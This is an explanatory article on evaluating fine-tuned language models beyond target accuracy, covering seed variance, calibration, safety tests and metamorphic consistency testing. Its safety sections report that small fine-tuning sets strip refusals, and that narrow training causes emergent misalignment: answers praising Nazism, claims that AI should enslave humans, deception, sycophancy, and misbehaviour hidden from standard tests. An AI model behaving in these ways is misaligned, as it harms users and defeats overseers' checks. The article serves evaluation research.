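# Evaluating fine-tuned models beyond target accuracy: consistency under perturbation, retention and interpretability

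## What does accuracy on the target task leave out?

Fine-tuning means training an existing machine-learning model further, usually on a fairly small set of specialised examples, so that it does one job better. Developers commonly use it to turn a general language model into a particular product. They mostly judge the result by its accuracy on that job, which is a reasonable starting point but gives little information about what else the training changed in the model.

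### The basic terms

For example, an online shop might want a general assistant to sort customer messages into complaints, refund requests, technical faults and other categories. The assistant is a language model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of adjustable numbers called weights. The *starting model* is the assistant before the shop modifies it, even if its maker had already tuned it to follow instructions.

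The shop's staff label 6,000 old messages. They set aside a random 1,000 as the *held-out test set*, which the model never trains on. The training program goes through the other 5,000, adjusting the weights slightly each time to make the right label more probable. This is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), because the example answers come from outside the model. In *on-policy training*, the model would learn from its own outputs. It would label messages itself, a grader would score the attempts, and training would make the high-scoring attempts more likely.

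Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the tuned model uses W + BA, where B and A are thin tables that take little compute to train. For a W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while rank-4 LoRA adjusts only 32,768.

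Training programs save the weights as they go, and each saved set is a *checkpoint*. An evaluation always tests a checkpoint. Training also involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples and the initial values of any newly added weights. The *random seed* is the number that starts the random-number generator behind these choices. The shop has no reason to prefer a seed of 43 to 42, so changing the seed is a good way to test how much the outcome depends on chance.

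### What the number estimates

*Target accuracy* is the share of held-out messages that the checkpoint labels correctly. If those messages are a random draw from the same stream as the training messages, target accuracy estimates the chance that the checkpoint will correctly label the next message from that stream. With 900 right out of 1,000, the estimate is 90%, give or take about two points of sampling error. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats such a test as a contract that covers only aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution.

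The shop's 90% score does not show whether the assistant would give the same label if a customer worded a request differently, because each test message appears in only one wording. Fine-tuning can make the assistant more or less consistent in this respect. No test message asks for a translation or for something the assistant should refuse, so the assistant could have lost both abilities, a loss known as forgetting, without any effect on the score.

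The score also doesn't show how the model arrived at a label. If most complaints in the shop's archive contain an exclamation mark, a model that relies on exclamation marks will do well on the held-out messages too, because they come from the same archive. D'Amour and colleagues describe a neural network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought cancerous. Test photographs from the same clinics would also contain the ink.

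### Underspecification

Even when the training data reward a shortcut, they do not always determine whether a model learns it. D'Amour and colleagues noticed that if the data forced the shortcut, two models from the same training procedure should show the same defect. Often they do not, because the outcome also depends on accidents such as the random seed.

They call this *underspecification*. A training pipeline is underspecified when it can return many different models with about the same held-out performance. If only held-out performance guides the choice among these models, the choice is arbitrary in every other respect, even when one of them is exactly what the user needs.

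The language experiment used five copies of BERT, a 340-million-parameter language model, each trained from scratch with a different seed and then fine-tuned 20 times with further seeds, giving 100 models per task. One task was MNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test. Their scores varied far more on most of the stress tests, which use misspelt sentences, added meaningless phrases or pairs built to defeat a known shortcut. A model's rank on the standard test was also a poor guide to its rank on most stress tests. The rank correlation was 0.07 on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which shared words no longer signal that one sentence follows from the other, though it reached about 0.4 for misspelt sentences.

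The second task was to score how similar two sentences are. The researchers had each model compare "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", took the difference between the two scores, and repeated this for many professions. They then correlated the differences with the real share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 in some models to 0.7 in others, while performance on the task itself stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. Some runs relied on gender stereotypes much more than others, and the task score would have been little help in identifying them.

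Part of this spread comes from the seeds used in the original training, which a team that downloads one released model cannot vary. BERT is also small and old by present standards. But D'Amour and colleagues varied only seeds, and they expect that changing other arbitrary settings would reveal more variation. They conclude that a stress-test result applies only to the checkpoint tested and does not carry over to the method that produced it.

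### Disagreement on the test set itself

Two models with the same accuracy can make different predictions even on unperturbed test items. Du and Nguyen (2023), in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, give the extreme case, in which two models both score 50% but are right on opposite halves of the test set. More generally, two models with the same accuracy *a* of at least one half can disagree on up to a fraction 2(1 − *a*) of the items, a maximum reached when they never err on the same item. At 90% accuracy, that is 20% of the items. Du and Nguyen also point out that two models that agree on every item can still differ in their internal representations.

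In real runs, disagreement stays well below the limit but above zero. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a close relative of BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, mean accuracy was 85.05% with a standard deviation of only 0.24 points. Yet two runs agreed, on average, on 94.78% of the questions, so about one answer in twenty depended on the seed.

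The most direct evidence on fine-tuned language models comes from Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*. They turned rows of tables into sentences of the form "The *column name* is *value*" and fine-tuned two language models, T0 and FLAN-T5, to classify them. For each combination of dataset and training-set size they trained 40 models that differed only in seed, and they compared models whose accuracy lay within a tolerance of two points. One dataset, German Credit, describes loan applicants, and the model must decide whether each is a good or a bad risk. With 512 training examples the results were these:

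| Model and fine-tuning method | Mean accuracy | Applicants with conflicting labels | Most labels changed by swapping one model for another | Average disagreement between two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0, T-Few | 72% | 23% | 12% | 7% |
| T0, LoRA | 72% | 21% | 14% | 8% |
| FLAN-T5, T-Few | 69.4% | 35.5% | 16.5% | 12.9% |

T-Few is another method that trains only a small number of added weights. The third column shows the share of applicants on whom at least two of the models disagree, which Hamman and colleagues call *arbitrariness*. The fourth shows how often a reference model disagrees with the competitor that differs from it most often.

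The 23% can only grow as more runs are compared, because one dissenting model in 40 is enough for an applicant to count as contested. The 7% does not have this problem, and it better indicates what would happen if the lender retrained once. Together, the two figures imply that if the models split the same way on every contested applicant, about seven of the 40 would give a different decision from the other 33. A lender who trains a single model cannot tell whether its decision on such an applicant is the majority or the minority one.

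More training data did not reliably reduce arbitrariness. For T0 with T-Few, going from 64 to 512 examples barely changed accuracy on German Credit (71% to 72%), and arbitrariness rose from 18% to 23%. On a dataset of car evaluations, accuracy rose from 81% to 94% over the same range and arbitrariness fell from 19% to 8%. Arbitrariness seems to depend on accuracy, as the limit of 2(1 − *a*) would suggest. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) similarly reports that medical models with statistically indistinguishable performance gave different predictions for the same patient, and that larger models did this less because they were more accurate.

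Statisticians call this phenomenon the Rashomon effect or predictive multiplicity. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that it is called *churn* in industry, where it is a concern because answers that change with no gain in accuracy disrupt the systems built around the old model.

Hamman and colleagues propose a score for finding the contested cases that requires one trained model instead of 40. They sample 30 points close to the input in the model's numerical representation of it, take the average confidence at those points, and subtract the average amount by which that confidence differs from the confidence at the input itself. With 128 examples on the car data, this score had a rank correlation of 0.97 with arbitrariness, compared with 0.56 for plain confidence. With 512 examples, plain confidence did better, at 0.91 compared with 0.68 for the score. The score is useful for screening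 for contested cases, but it does not replace retraining.

Averaging several runs also helps. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) combined fine-tuned models and sent doubtful cases to a human reviewer. This missed fewer errors than checking a single model, but moderately increased referrals. Banerjee and colleagues add that agreement doesn't prove correctness, since all the models may be wrong together.

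### Does this still hold for larger models?

Much of the evidence so far comes from models that are small by today's standards, and there is some reason to expect the effect to shrink with size. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that when language models were trained from scratch with different seeds, larger ones became more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did. That finding doesn't cover fine-tuning, however, and the few results on fine-tuning larger models are less reassuring.

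*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports using LoRA to fine-tune a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Changing the seed lowered the mean score from 76.2 to 68.7, a larger shift than any change of data or method in the study produced. The model omitted the answer line that the scoring program looks for on 41% of items, up from 10%, so formatting probably explains part of the drop. The reasoning stayed entirely in Greek under every seed. The model has a mixture-of-experts architecture, which routes each token through only some of its parameters, and the study does not establish whether this amplifies the effect of the seed.

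The disagreement can also be slight. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports that two QLoRA runs with the same test score disagreed on 17 of 1,000 items. QLoRA is a version of LoRA that works on a compressed starting model. How much the seed matters evidently depends on the task, so a developer has to measure it.

Other metrics can vary more than accuracy across seeds. *Persuasion Index* (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa with ten seeds. On one dataset, accuracy was 0.510 with a standard deviation of 0.022, while recall, the share of actual positives that the model catches, was 0.590 with a standard deviation of 0.256. An accuracy of 0.510 is poor, but for the shop, that much variation in recall would be the difference between a model that misses most complaints and one that catches nearly all of them, at about the same accuracy.

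### The profile

The remedy is to report a *profile*, which lists a checkpoint's results on all the criteria that matter for its use, each beside the same measurement on the starting model. The profile includes target accuracy, how stable the answers are when inputs change in harmless ways, how well the model still performs on other tasks (including whether it still behaves safely), and anything established by examining the model's internals.

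Most of these numbers are hard to interpret without the starting model's result. Suppose the shop's classifier changes its label on 8% of reworded messages. If the starting model did so on 15%, fine-tuning has made the labels steadier, but if it did so on only 3%, the gain in accuracy came with a loss of stability. The comparison works only if both models are tested with the same items, instructions and scoring rule. Otherwise, the difference combines the effects of fine-tuning and the changed test.

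A profile describes one checkpoint, so a claim about a training method needs profiles from several runs, and a handful may be too few. In *AQLoRA* (2026), a comparison of two LoRA methods, one looked far less reproducible than the other after three seeds each (p = .03), but the difference disappeared with a fourth seed (p = .60). Results also varied as much across three runs with the same seed as across six runs with different seeds, because training ran without the options that make the hardware's arithmetic repeat exactly. Real differences are clearer with more runs. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, using 15 seeds for each method. In one set-up, LoRA trailed by 2.75 points on average, and 12 of its 15 runs scored below the worst run of full fine-tuning.

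## Which other changes should be measured after fine-tuning?

A profile could list hundreds of test results, most of them useless to a team deciding whether to release a model. A criterion earns its place if it meets four conditions:

1. Fine-tuning can change it while target accuracy stays the same.
2. Evaluators can measure it on the starting model too.
3. Its changes are larger than the noise in the measurement.
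4. Some result would change the decision to use the model.

A measure that always rises and falls with target accuracy adds no information. Each measure also needs a value for the starting model, so that the profile can compare the model before and after fine-tuning. Noise comes from the limited number of test items, chance in generating text, and errors in marking the answers. With 440 test prompts and a true rate of 80%, the limited number of prompts alone gives a margin of error of almost four percentage points either way. The shop can skip a test if it would release its message sorter whatever the result.

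Nobody can list in advance everything that fine-tuning might break. Researchers found some of the effects described below only because they tested abilities that seemed irrelevant to the training. This is a good reason to run open-ended tests alongside the profile. Not every result belongs in the profile, though, since among 50 criteria a few will look worse by chance.

Consistency under rewording meets all four conditions for most products. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT models and found that stability can vary while accuracy barely changes, and narrow tuning may even leave a model contradicting itself. The shop would probably reject a sorter that changed a third of its labels when customers rephrased their messages. Retention is by definition a comparison between a checkpoint and its starting model, and it affects the decision whenever the product needs an ability outside the target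 task. Interpretability fits the conditions less well because the noise in its findings is hard to estimate and few of them would settle a decision alone. They may be more useful for diagnosing why another result changed.

### Safety behaviour

Developers train general assistants to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning can weaken these refusals even when the data is harmless. A safety test usually sends the model a set of harmful requests and counts how many it fulfils. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on public collections of everyday requests with helpful answers, such as Alpaca and Dolly. They then sent the models 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and GPT-4 graded each reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Harmfulness rose, though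 less than after deliberate tuning on harmful examples. Ten harmful examples, costing under $0.20, were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any request.

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons for the loss of safety. The model may forget its safety training as it learns new material, or data in which every request gets a helpful answer may push it towards compliance in general. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.2-1B answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions itself and then tuned it on its own answers. The resulting model was much less harmful than the same model tuned on the original answers. The process of fine-tuning alone therefore doesn't explain most of the damage, and the new content or format of the original answers seems to matter more. However, the experiment doesn't separate Qi and colleagues'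 two explanations, because a model already assigns high probability to its own answers, so training on them changes its weights little.

In that study, Fraser and colleagues mainly wanted to see how repeatable safety scores are. They produced 150 checkpoints from two small open models and tested them on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe instructions. Every combination of model and original dataset became more harmful, but the size of the increase was unclear. Llama-3.2-1B, tuned on Dolly for four passes through the data, fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests depending on the seed. A single checkpoint's score also varied between tests when the model sampled its words at random, and the spread was generally wider after fine-tuning than before. One checkpoint rebuked the user for a racist request on one attempt and fulfilled it on another.

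Even a team deciding whether to release a single checkpoint therefore needs to run the safety test on it several times. GPT-4o-mini was an exception to the general pattern, since it became less harmful after tuning through OpenAI's interface. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures that outsiders cannot inspect.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) measured both target accuracy and safety in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They used LoRA to tune four models on five harmless datasets, then sent each checkpoint 1,840 unsafe prompts from several benchmarks. Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe content, judged the replies. The table shows the most accurate checkpoint for school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and for multiple-choice science questions (ARC).

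| Starting model and task | Target accuracy, before → after | Replies judged harmful, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | 9.7% → 35.8% | 9.4% → 11.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 45.9% → 68.5% | 5.1% → 6.9% |
| Qwen-3-4B, mathematics | 57.7% → 72.8% | 27.0% → 8.5% |
| Qwen-3-8B, mathematics | 44.4% → 76.8% | 6.8% → 7.0% |
| Qwen-3-4B, science | 78.2% → 86.9% | 27.0% → 48.7% |
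| Qwen-3-8B, science | 86.4% → 91.0% | 6.8% → 35.8% |

After fine-tuning on mathematics, three of the models became less safe by under two points, a small change compared with the nine-point spread across seeds in the earlier study. Qwen-3-4B became much safer. The alarming results in the last two rows largely reflect a fault in the measurement. The science task trains a model to reply with a single letter, and the tuned Qwen models often replied the same way to harmful requests. Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. To catch such cases, Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting the perplexity of the replies, which measures how improbable the text is according to another language model. Reading a sample of the replies would also catch them.

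Fine-tuning can appear to make a model more or less harmful depending on the test. After tuning on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was less harmful than before on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on BeaverTails-Intent, another set of prompts. When Llama-3.2-1B was tuned on Alpaca, the share of replies that Llama Guard judged harmful fell during training, while the share that fulfilled the request rose. A reply can fulfil a request without being harmful, so evaluators should state which share they report in a profile.

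Safety can change while accuracy stays about the same. SafeLoRA adjusts the LoRA update after training to protect the weights associated with safe behaviour. On mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B, it reached 67.8% accuracy with 3.2% harmful replies, compared with 68.5% and 6.9% for ordinary LoRA. But SafeLoRA doesn't reliably help. With Qwen-3-8B on a different science dataset, its most accurate checkpoint was less accurate and more harmful than LoRA's.

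### Emergent misalignment

A model can keep refusing harmful requests but still behave badly on innocent ones. *Emergent misalignment* occurs when training on a narrow task makes a model behave worse in unrelated areas. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. These answers included praise of Nazi ideology and claims that AI should enslave humans.

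Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues infer that the intent implied by the training examples matters, as well as their content. Unlike models tuned to stop refusing, their insecure-code models mostly continued to refuse harmful requests, so a refusal test would miss the problem. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in a Qwen model, but a standard benchmark of harmful requests showed no strong sign of it.

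The measured rate of emergent misalignment depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the original rate of 20% came from eight selected questions, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions. Betley and colleagues also saw more misaligned answers when they asked for replies formatted as Python code, even from models that had seemed unaffected.

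Rao and colleagues warn that the length of training answers can affect whether a fine-tuned model appears misaligned. Training on forty examples of sound financial advice appeared to reverse the misalignment caused by risky advice, and even to protect the model from a second round of it. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, the risky data misaligned the model again.

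The most systematic evidence so far comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect and measured eight behaviours, among them deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They removed test items on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour they took the rise in its rate and divided it by the largest rise possible:

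Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model discriminated in 10% of its answers before tuning and 28% after, Δ is 0.18 / 0.90 = 0.20. Models tuned on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no change, so neither the test prompts nor fine-tuning itself explains the results.

Domingues and colleagues also asked every checkpoint the eight original questions. The resulting rate tracked the average Δ well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but was a poor indicator of which behaviours had changed. Two checkpoints with the same rate typically differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they differed most, compared with 0.07 from resampling the test items alone. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on the insecure-code dataset gave a rate of zero on the original questions, although discrimination rose by 0.18. A single rate is therefore adequate for detecting severe cases,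 but a low rate is weak evidence that behaviour did not change.

Models differed widely. Ministral-3-14B had an average Δ of 0.565, but it also lost nearly seven points of general capability, which may account for part of its Δ. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 0.001, possibly because LoRA applies to less of its unusual architecture. Betley and colleagues had found the effect strongest in the most capable models they tested, at about 50% for GPT-4.1. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation with size, and their two newest models changed least. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so the ranking could change with other seeds.

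Given the near-zero result with good answers, correct, well-meant training data probably carries little of this particular risk. The risk grows if the answers contain bad advice or hidden faults, and remedies may conceal it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three remedies: mixing in harmless data, tuning afterwards on good behaviour, and inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for the bad behaviour so that the model is less likely to adopt it generally. All three could produce models that passed standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues. Since such cues are hard to predict, the test should at least include prompts that resemble the training data.

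### Calibration and truthfulness

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. If the shop's sorter reports 90% confidence on each of 100 messages and labels 90 correctly, it is calibrated on those messages. If it labels only 70 correctly, it is overconfident by 20 points. The *expected calibration error* is the average of such gaps across groups of answers with similar confidence. Fine-tuning could change the reported confidence without changing any labels, so target accuracy doesn't measure calibration. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports that fine-tuning CLIP, a model that matches images with text, raised accuracy and also raised calibration error on every test set.

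Another common measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Multiplied by 100, the score is 9 for the sorter with 90 correct labels and 25 for the one with 70.

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, plot the Brier score and two tests of truthfulness against target accuracy. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, an upper limit on the forgetting in one training step. The limit's main term is the learning rate times the square root of the current loss (the model's error on the training examples), so their method, FINCH, uses a low learning rate while the loss is high and raises it as the loss falls.

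The experiment below fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on facts about invented authors. TruthfulQA tests whether a model chooses true answers over common falsehoods, and HaluEval tests whether it can tell a made-up answer from a correct one. The last three columns show changes from the starting model, in points.

| Training method | Target accuracy | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 53.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
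| Standard SFT | 83.5% | −13.9 | −9.8 | +14.7 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | −2.6 | +3.3 | +9.1 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −16.4 | −4.3 | +14.9 |
| STM | 53.8% | −0.7 | +3.7 | +1.9 |

Standard SFT and FINCH differ by only 0.2 points in target accuracy but by more than 11 on TruthfulQA, so a team that measured only accuracy would have no reason to prefer either. Side effects are also hard to interpret without target accuracy. STM, which skips the words that are hardest for the model, did little harm because it taught the model almost nothing.

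The Brier column shows scores that Prashant and colleagues measured on TruthfulQA. A Brier score gets worse when accuracy falls, even if calibration stays perfect. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives its answers 70% confidence scores 21, compared with 9 for a model that is right 90% of the time with 90% confidence. Part of the 14.7-point rise may therefore reflect lost accuracy on TruthfulQA, so evaluators interested in calibration itself should also report calibration error. The figures also come from one small model, on the task where truthfulness fell most out of the three tested.

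### Right answers on wrong evidence

A text classifier that relies on exclamation marks can be right for a bad reason, and fine-tuning can make this more common even as accuracy improves. *Beyond Accuracy* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in image classifiers, where valid evidence means the part of the picture that shows the object, and proposes two metrics. *Prediction Trustworthiness* is the share of correct predictions that are based on valid evidence. *Inference Reliability* is how often predictions based on valid evidence are correct.

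Fine-tuning lowered trustworthiness, the share of correct predictions that rest on valid evidence. For one CLIP model on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the fall was about 4% to 6%, depending on the tuning method. But fine-tuning raised reliability, which is how often a model is right when it uses valid evidence.

An invented example shows how both can happen. Of 100 images, a model uses valid evidence on 50 and invalid evidence on the other 50:

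| | Correct, valid evidence | Correct, invalid evidence | Accuracy | Prediction Trustworthiness | Inference Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 40 | 10 | 50% | 40/50 = 80% | 40/50 = 80% |
| After tuning | 45 | 25 | 70% | 45/70 = 64% | 45/50 = 90% |

The tuned model classifies more images correctly in both groups, but most of the gain comes from images where it relies on the wrong part of the image. Those gains are the most likely to disappear when the backgrounds change. Reporting only one of the two metrics would make the tuning look entirely good or entirely bad.

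Both metrics depend on a method for identifying which part of the image a prediction relied on, and such methods can be wrong. A model can also apparently learn to report the correct region without relying on it much more. *VIGOR* (2026) uses a model's attention, the weight it gives to each part of the image, as a sign of its evidence. Tuning Qwen2.5-VL-3B to locate objects explicitly raised the share of cases in which its attention pointed to the right place only from 34.6% to 35.0%.

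### How the intended use decides

The shop's sorter produces one of a few labels, and the software around it can discard anything else. Its refusal rate therefore matters little, because nobody can get instructions for a crime out of it. A safety test should fit what the sorter does, for instance by checking that a message containing a threat still reaches a human. Vishnubhotla and colleagues similarly suggest recasting safety prompts in the format of the tuned task. Consistency is essential because customers word the same complaint in many ways. Calibration is essential if the shop sends low-confidence messages to its staff, and the evidence the sorter bases its labels on matters if future messages will differ from the archive. The shop needs the model to retain little of its earlier abilities beyond the languages its customers write in.

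A general assistant has to handle whatever its users ask, so refusals, responses to harmless questions, truthfulness and retention are all essential. A gain of a few points on one task would rarely justify a serious loss in any of them. The same checkpoint can also move from one kind of use to the other. If the shop later lets its sorter draft replies to customers, it will need the safety and truthfulness results that it could previously do without, even though the weights are the same.

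## How is a perturbation-consistency test built?

Software testers often have to check programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance. One solution is to check how the outputs relate to each other. A tester may not know the square of 48,317, but −48,317 must have the same square. If a program gives different squares for the two numbers, it has a fault, and the tester can find it without knowing the right answer. T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed this method in 1998 under the name *metamorphic testing* (Terragni, 2026, *From Untestable to Testable*).

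A *metamorphic relation* is the rule that links the outputs. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication, which for two inputs is:

R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here f is the model, x₁ is the original input and x₂ is the changed one. R_in might be "x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁" and R_out "the two labels are the same". If R_in holds but R_out does not, the model has made at least one mistake, although the test cannot show which answer is wrong. The test needs no labelled data, which suits language models because text is plentiful and labels are expensive. The online shop paid its staff to label 6,000 messages, but it can run this test on every unlabelled message in its archive.

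The paraphrase relation gives an *invariance test*, in which the answer should stay the same. In a *directional test*, the answer should change in a stated way. For example, adding emphatic adverbs to a film review should make its sentiment score stronger. A suite needs both types, because a sorter that labelled every message "complaint" would pass every invariance test, while directional tests alone would not detect a model that changes its answer when it shouldn't.

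In language processing, these tests go back largely to two proposals from 2020. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced CheckList, a method for testing a model's abilities one at a time. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, describe its three types of test: invariance tests, directional tests and minimum functionality tests, which are simple labelled examples of a single ability such as handling negation. Developers design their own CheckList suite and fill in templates to produce the examples. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, object that templates limit the variety of the examples and that a suite developers design themselves may miss a model's weaknesses. Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed *contrast sets*, which experts make by slightly editing existing test items by hand, usually so that the correct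 label changes. A model that relies on a shortcut will tend to keep its old answer.

### Building the test step by step

Suppose the shop starts with a held-out message from a customer who wants a refund. The table shows this message and three edited versions.

| Message | Correct label | Role in the test |
|---|---|---|
| I'd like my money back for the kettle I bought last week. | Refund request | Original |
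| Could you refund me for the kettle I bought last week? | Refund request | Valid invariance variant |
| I'm still waiting for my money back for the kettle I bought last week. | Complaint | Invalid invariance variant |
| I don't want my money back for the kettle I bought last week, I just can't get it to switch on. | Technical fault | Directional variant |

The shop first writes down the relation, which is how the label should respond when a message is edited. If two messages make the same request in different words, they should get the same label. If an edit turns a refund request into a report of a fault, the label should change from "refund request" to "technical fault". The relation has to name the new label, because a test that required only a change would also pass a sorter that switched to "complaint".

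**What to vary.** The sorter's input contains an instruction, the customer's message, some formatting and perhaps irrelevant text such as an email signature. The shop should vary one of these at a time so that it can tell what caused a change. The kettle variants change only the content of the message, and Cho and colleagues also kept the instruction fixed throughout their study. Variants of the instruction are useful if staff may reword it later. Even formatting can matter. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes a case in which extra spaces in a passage and question about glaciers changed GPT-4o's answer from the correct "unknown" to the incorrect "cirque".

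**Generating the variants.** A simple program can add typing errors, capitals or spaces. It is fast and repeatable, but it doesn't take meaning into account. A language model can write natural paraphrases, but it can also change the meaning. "I'm still waiting for my money back" looks like a paraphrase of the kettle message, but it adds a delay, which turns the message into a complaint. Language models can also get small edits wrong. In one of Cho and colleagues' tests, a model that had to misspell a word changed "capital" in "What is the capital of Chile?" to "apitpul", which even a careful reader might not recognise. Cho and colleagues used programs for 15 relations and a language model, Hermes 2, for the other 21. They also tested Hermes 2, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the results. The shop should generate its paraphrases with a different model from the one it is testing.

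To check whether each variant keeps the original message's meaning and label, a member of staff who hasn't seen the original labels the variant. If she labels the "still waiting" message a complaint, the shop removes it from the invariance test but can use it as a directional variant with "complaint" as the expected label.

The variants should come from held-out messages, and the shop should check that none of them closely matches a training message. This matters most if the shop adds paraphrases to the training data to make the sorter more consistent. If the same program wrote the training and test paraphrases, a good result might only show that the sorter had learned how that program rephrases messages. Public datasets are harder to keep separate from training data. Cho and colleagues found that models sometimes did suspiciously well on badly garbled inputs, and they suspect that the models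 had seen the data in training.

**Decoding and answer extraction should stay the same throughout the test.** Decoding is the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text. If it picks words at random, the sorter may label the kettle message differently on two runs, and the shop could mistake this for an effect of the wording. Setting the *temperature*, which controls the randomness, to zero removes most of the problem. As a control, the shop can submit each unchanged message twice and count how often the label differs. Answer extraction is the rule that turns a reply into a label. It should treat "Refund request", "refund request." and "This is a refund request" as the same answer. The shop should count replies with no valid label separately, since they indicate a formatting problem rather than a different classification.

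The shop gives the starting model and the fine-tuned sorter the same messages, instruction and extraction rule. Suppose the starting model labels the original, the valid paraphrase and the directional variant all as refund requests. It passes the invariance test but fails the directional one, perhaps because it reacts to the words "money back". If the fine-tuned sorter labels the first two as refund requests and the directional variant as a technical fault, it passes both tests. One message proves little, so a real test needs hundreds. Terragni suggests starting with five to ten relations and rerunning the tests whenever the model or its instructions change.

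### How many failures are real?

The largest study of this kind is by Cho and colleagues. They searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that described metamorphic relations for language tasks, and catalogued 191 relations. They implemented 36 of these and applied them to four tasks: answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, scoring sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things in a text. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, all now old models, on 561,267 test groups, each made up of an original input and one or more variants.

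On average, the models violated a relation in 18% of groups. The averages for the three models were fairly close, from 14% for GPT-4 to 21% for Hermes 2, but the rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. The 18% therefore reflects the mix of relations more than it reflects language models in general, and a team could change its own average substantially by choosing different tests. The relation with the 80% rate was directional. It swapped two entities whose relationship isn't symmetrical, such as a parent and a child, and the model should then have reversed the relationship it named.

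Many of the violations were false alarms. Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 by hand and judged 62% to be genuine faults. If that share held for all violations, the true failure rate would be about 11% rather than 18%. This estimate is rough because they sampled equally from every combination of model, task and relation, regardless of how many violations each had produced. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and task, so a team can't apply an average correction to its own results.

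The most common cause of false alarms was a bad variant, where the edit had changed the meaning when the answer was supposed to stay the same, or had changed too little when the answer was supposed to differ. Other false alarms came from comparing free-text answers. The researchers used a program that scored the similarity of two answers from their numerical representations, and it often failed to match "unknown" with a longer reply that meant the same thing. "Son" and "successor" are both acceptable answers for the relation between Charles I and Charles II, but the program could treat them as a contradiction. The shop avoids this second problem because it can compare its few fixed labels exactly.

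Repeating the test doesn't remove the false alarms. Cho and colleagues reran each of the 99,099 failed groups nine more times. About 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs, so they conclude that randomness is not a major concern. That seems a little generous, since the other 38% failed in five or fewer. More importantly, 46% of the false alarms caused by bad variants failed all ten times, compared with 21% of the genuine faults. Rerunning the test doesn't correct a variant that has the wrong meaning, so keeping only the most repeatable failures could increase the share that are false alarms.

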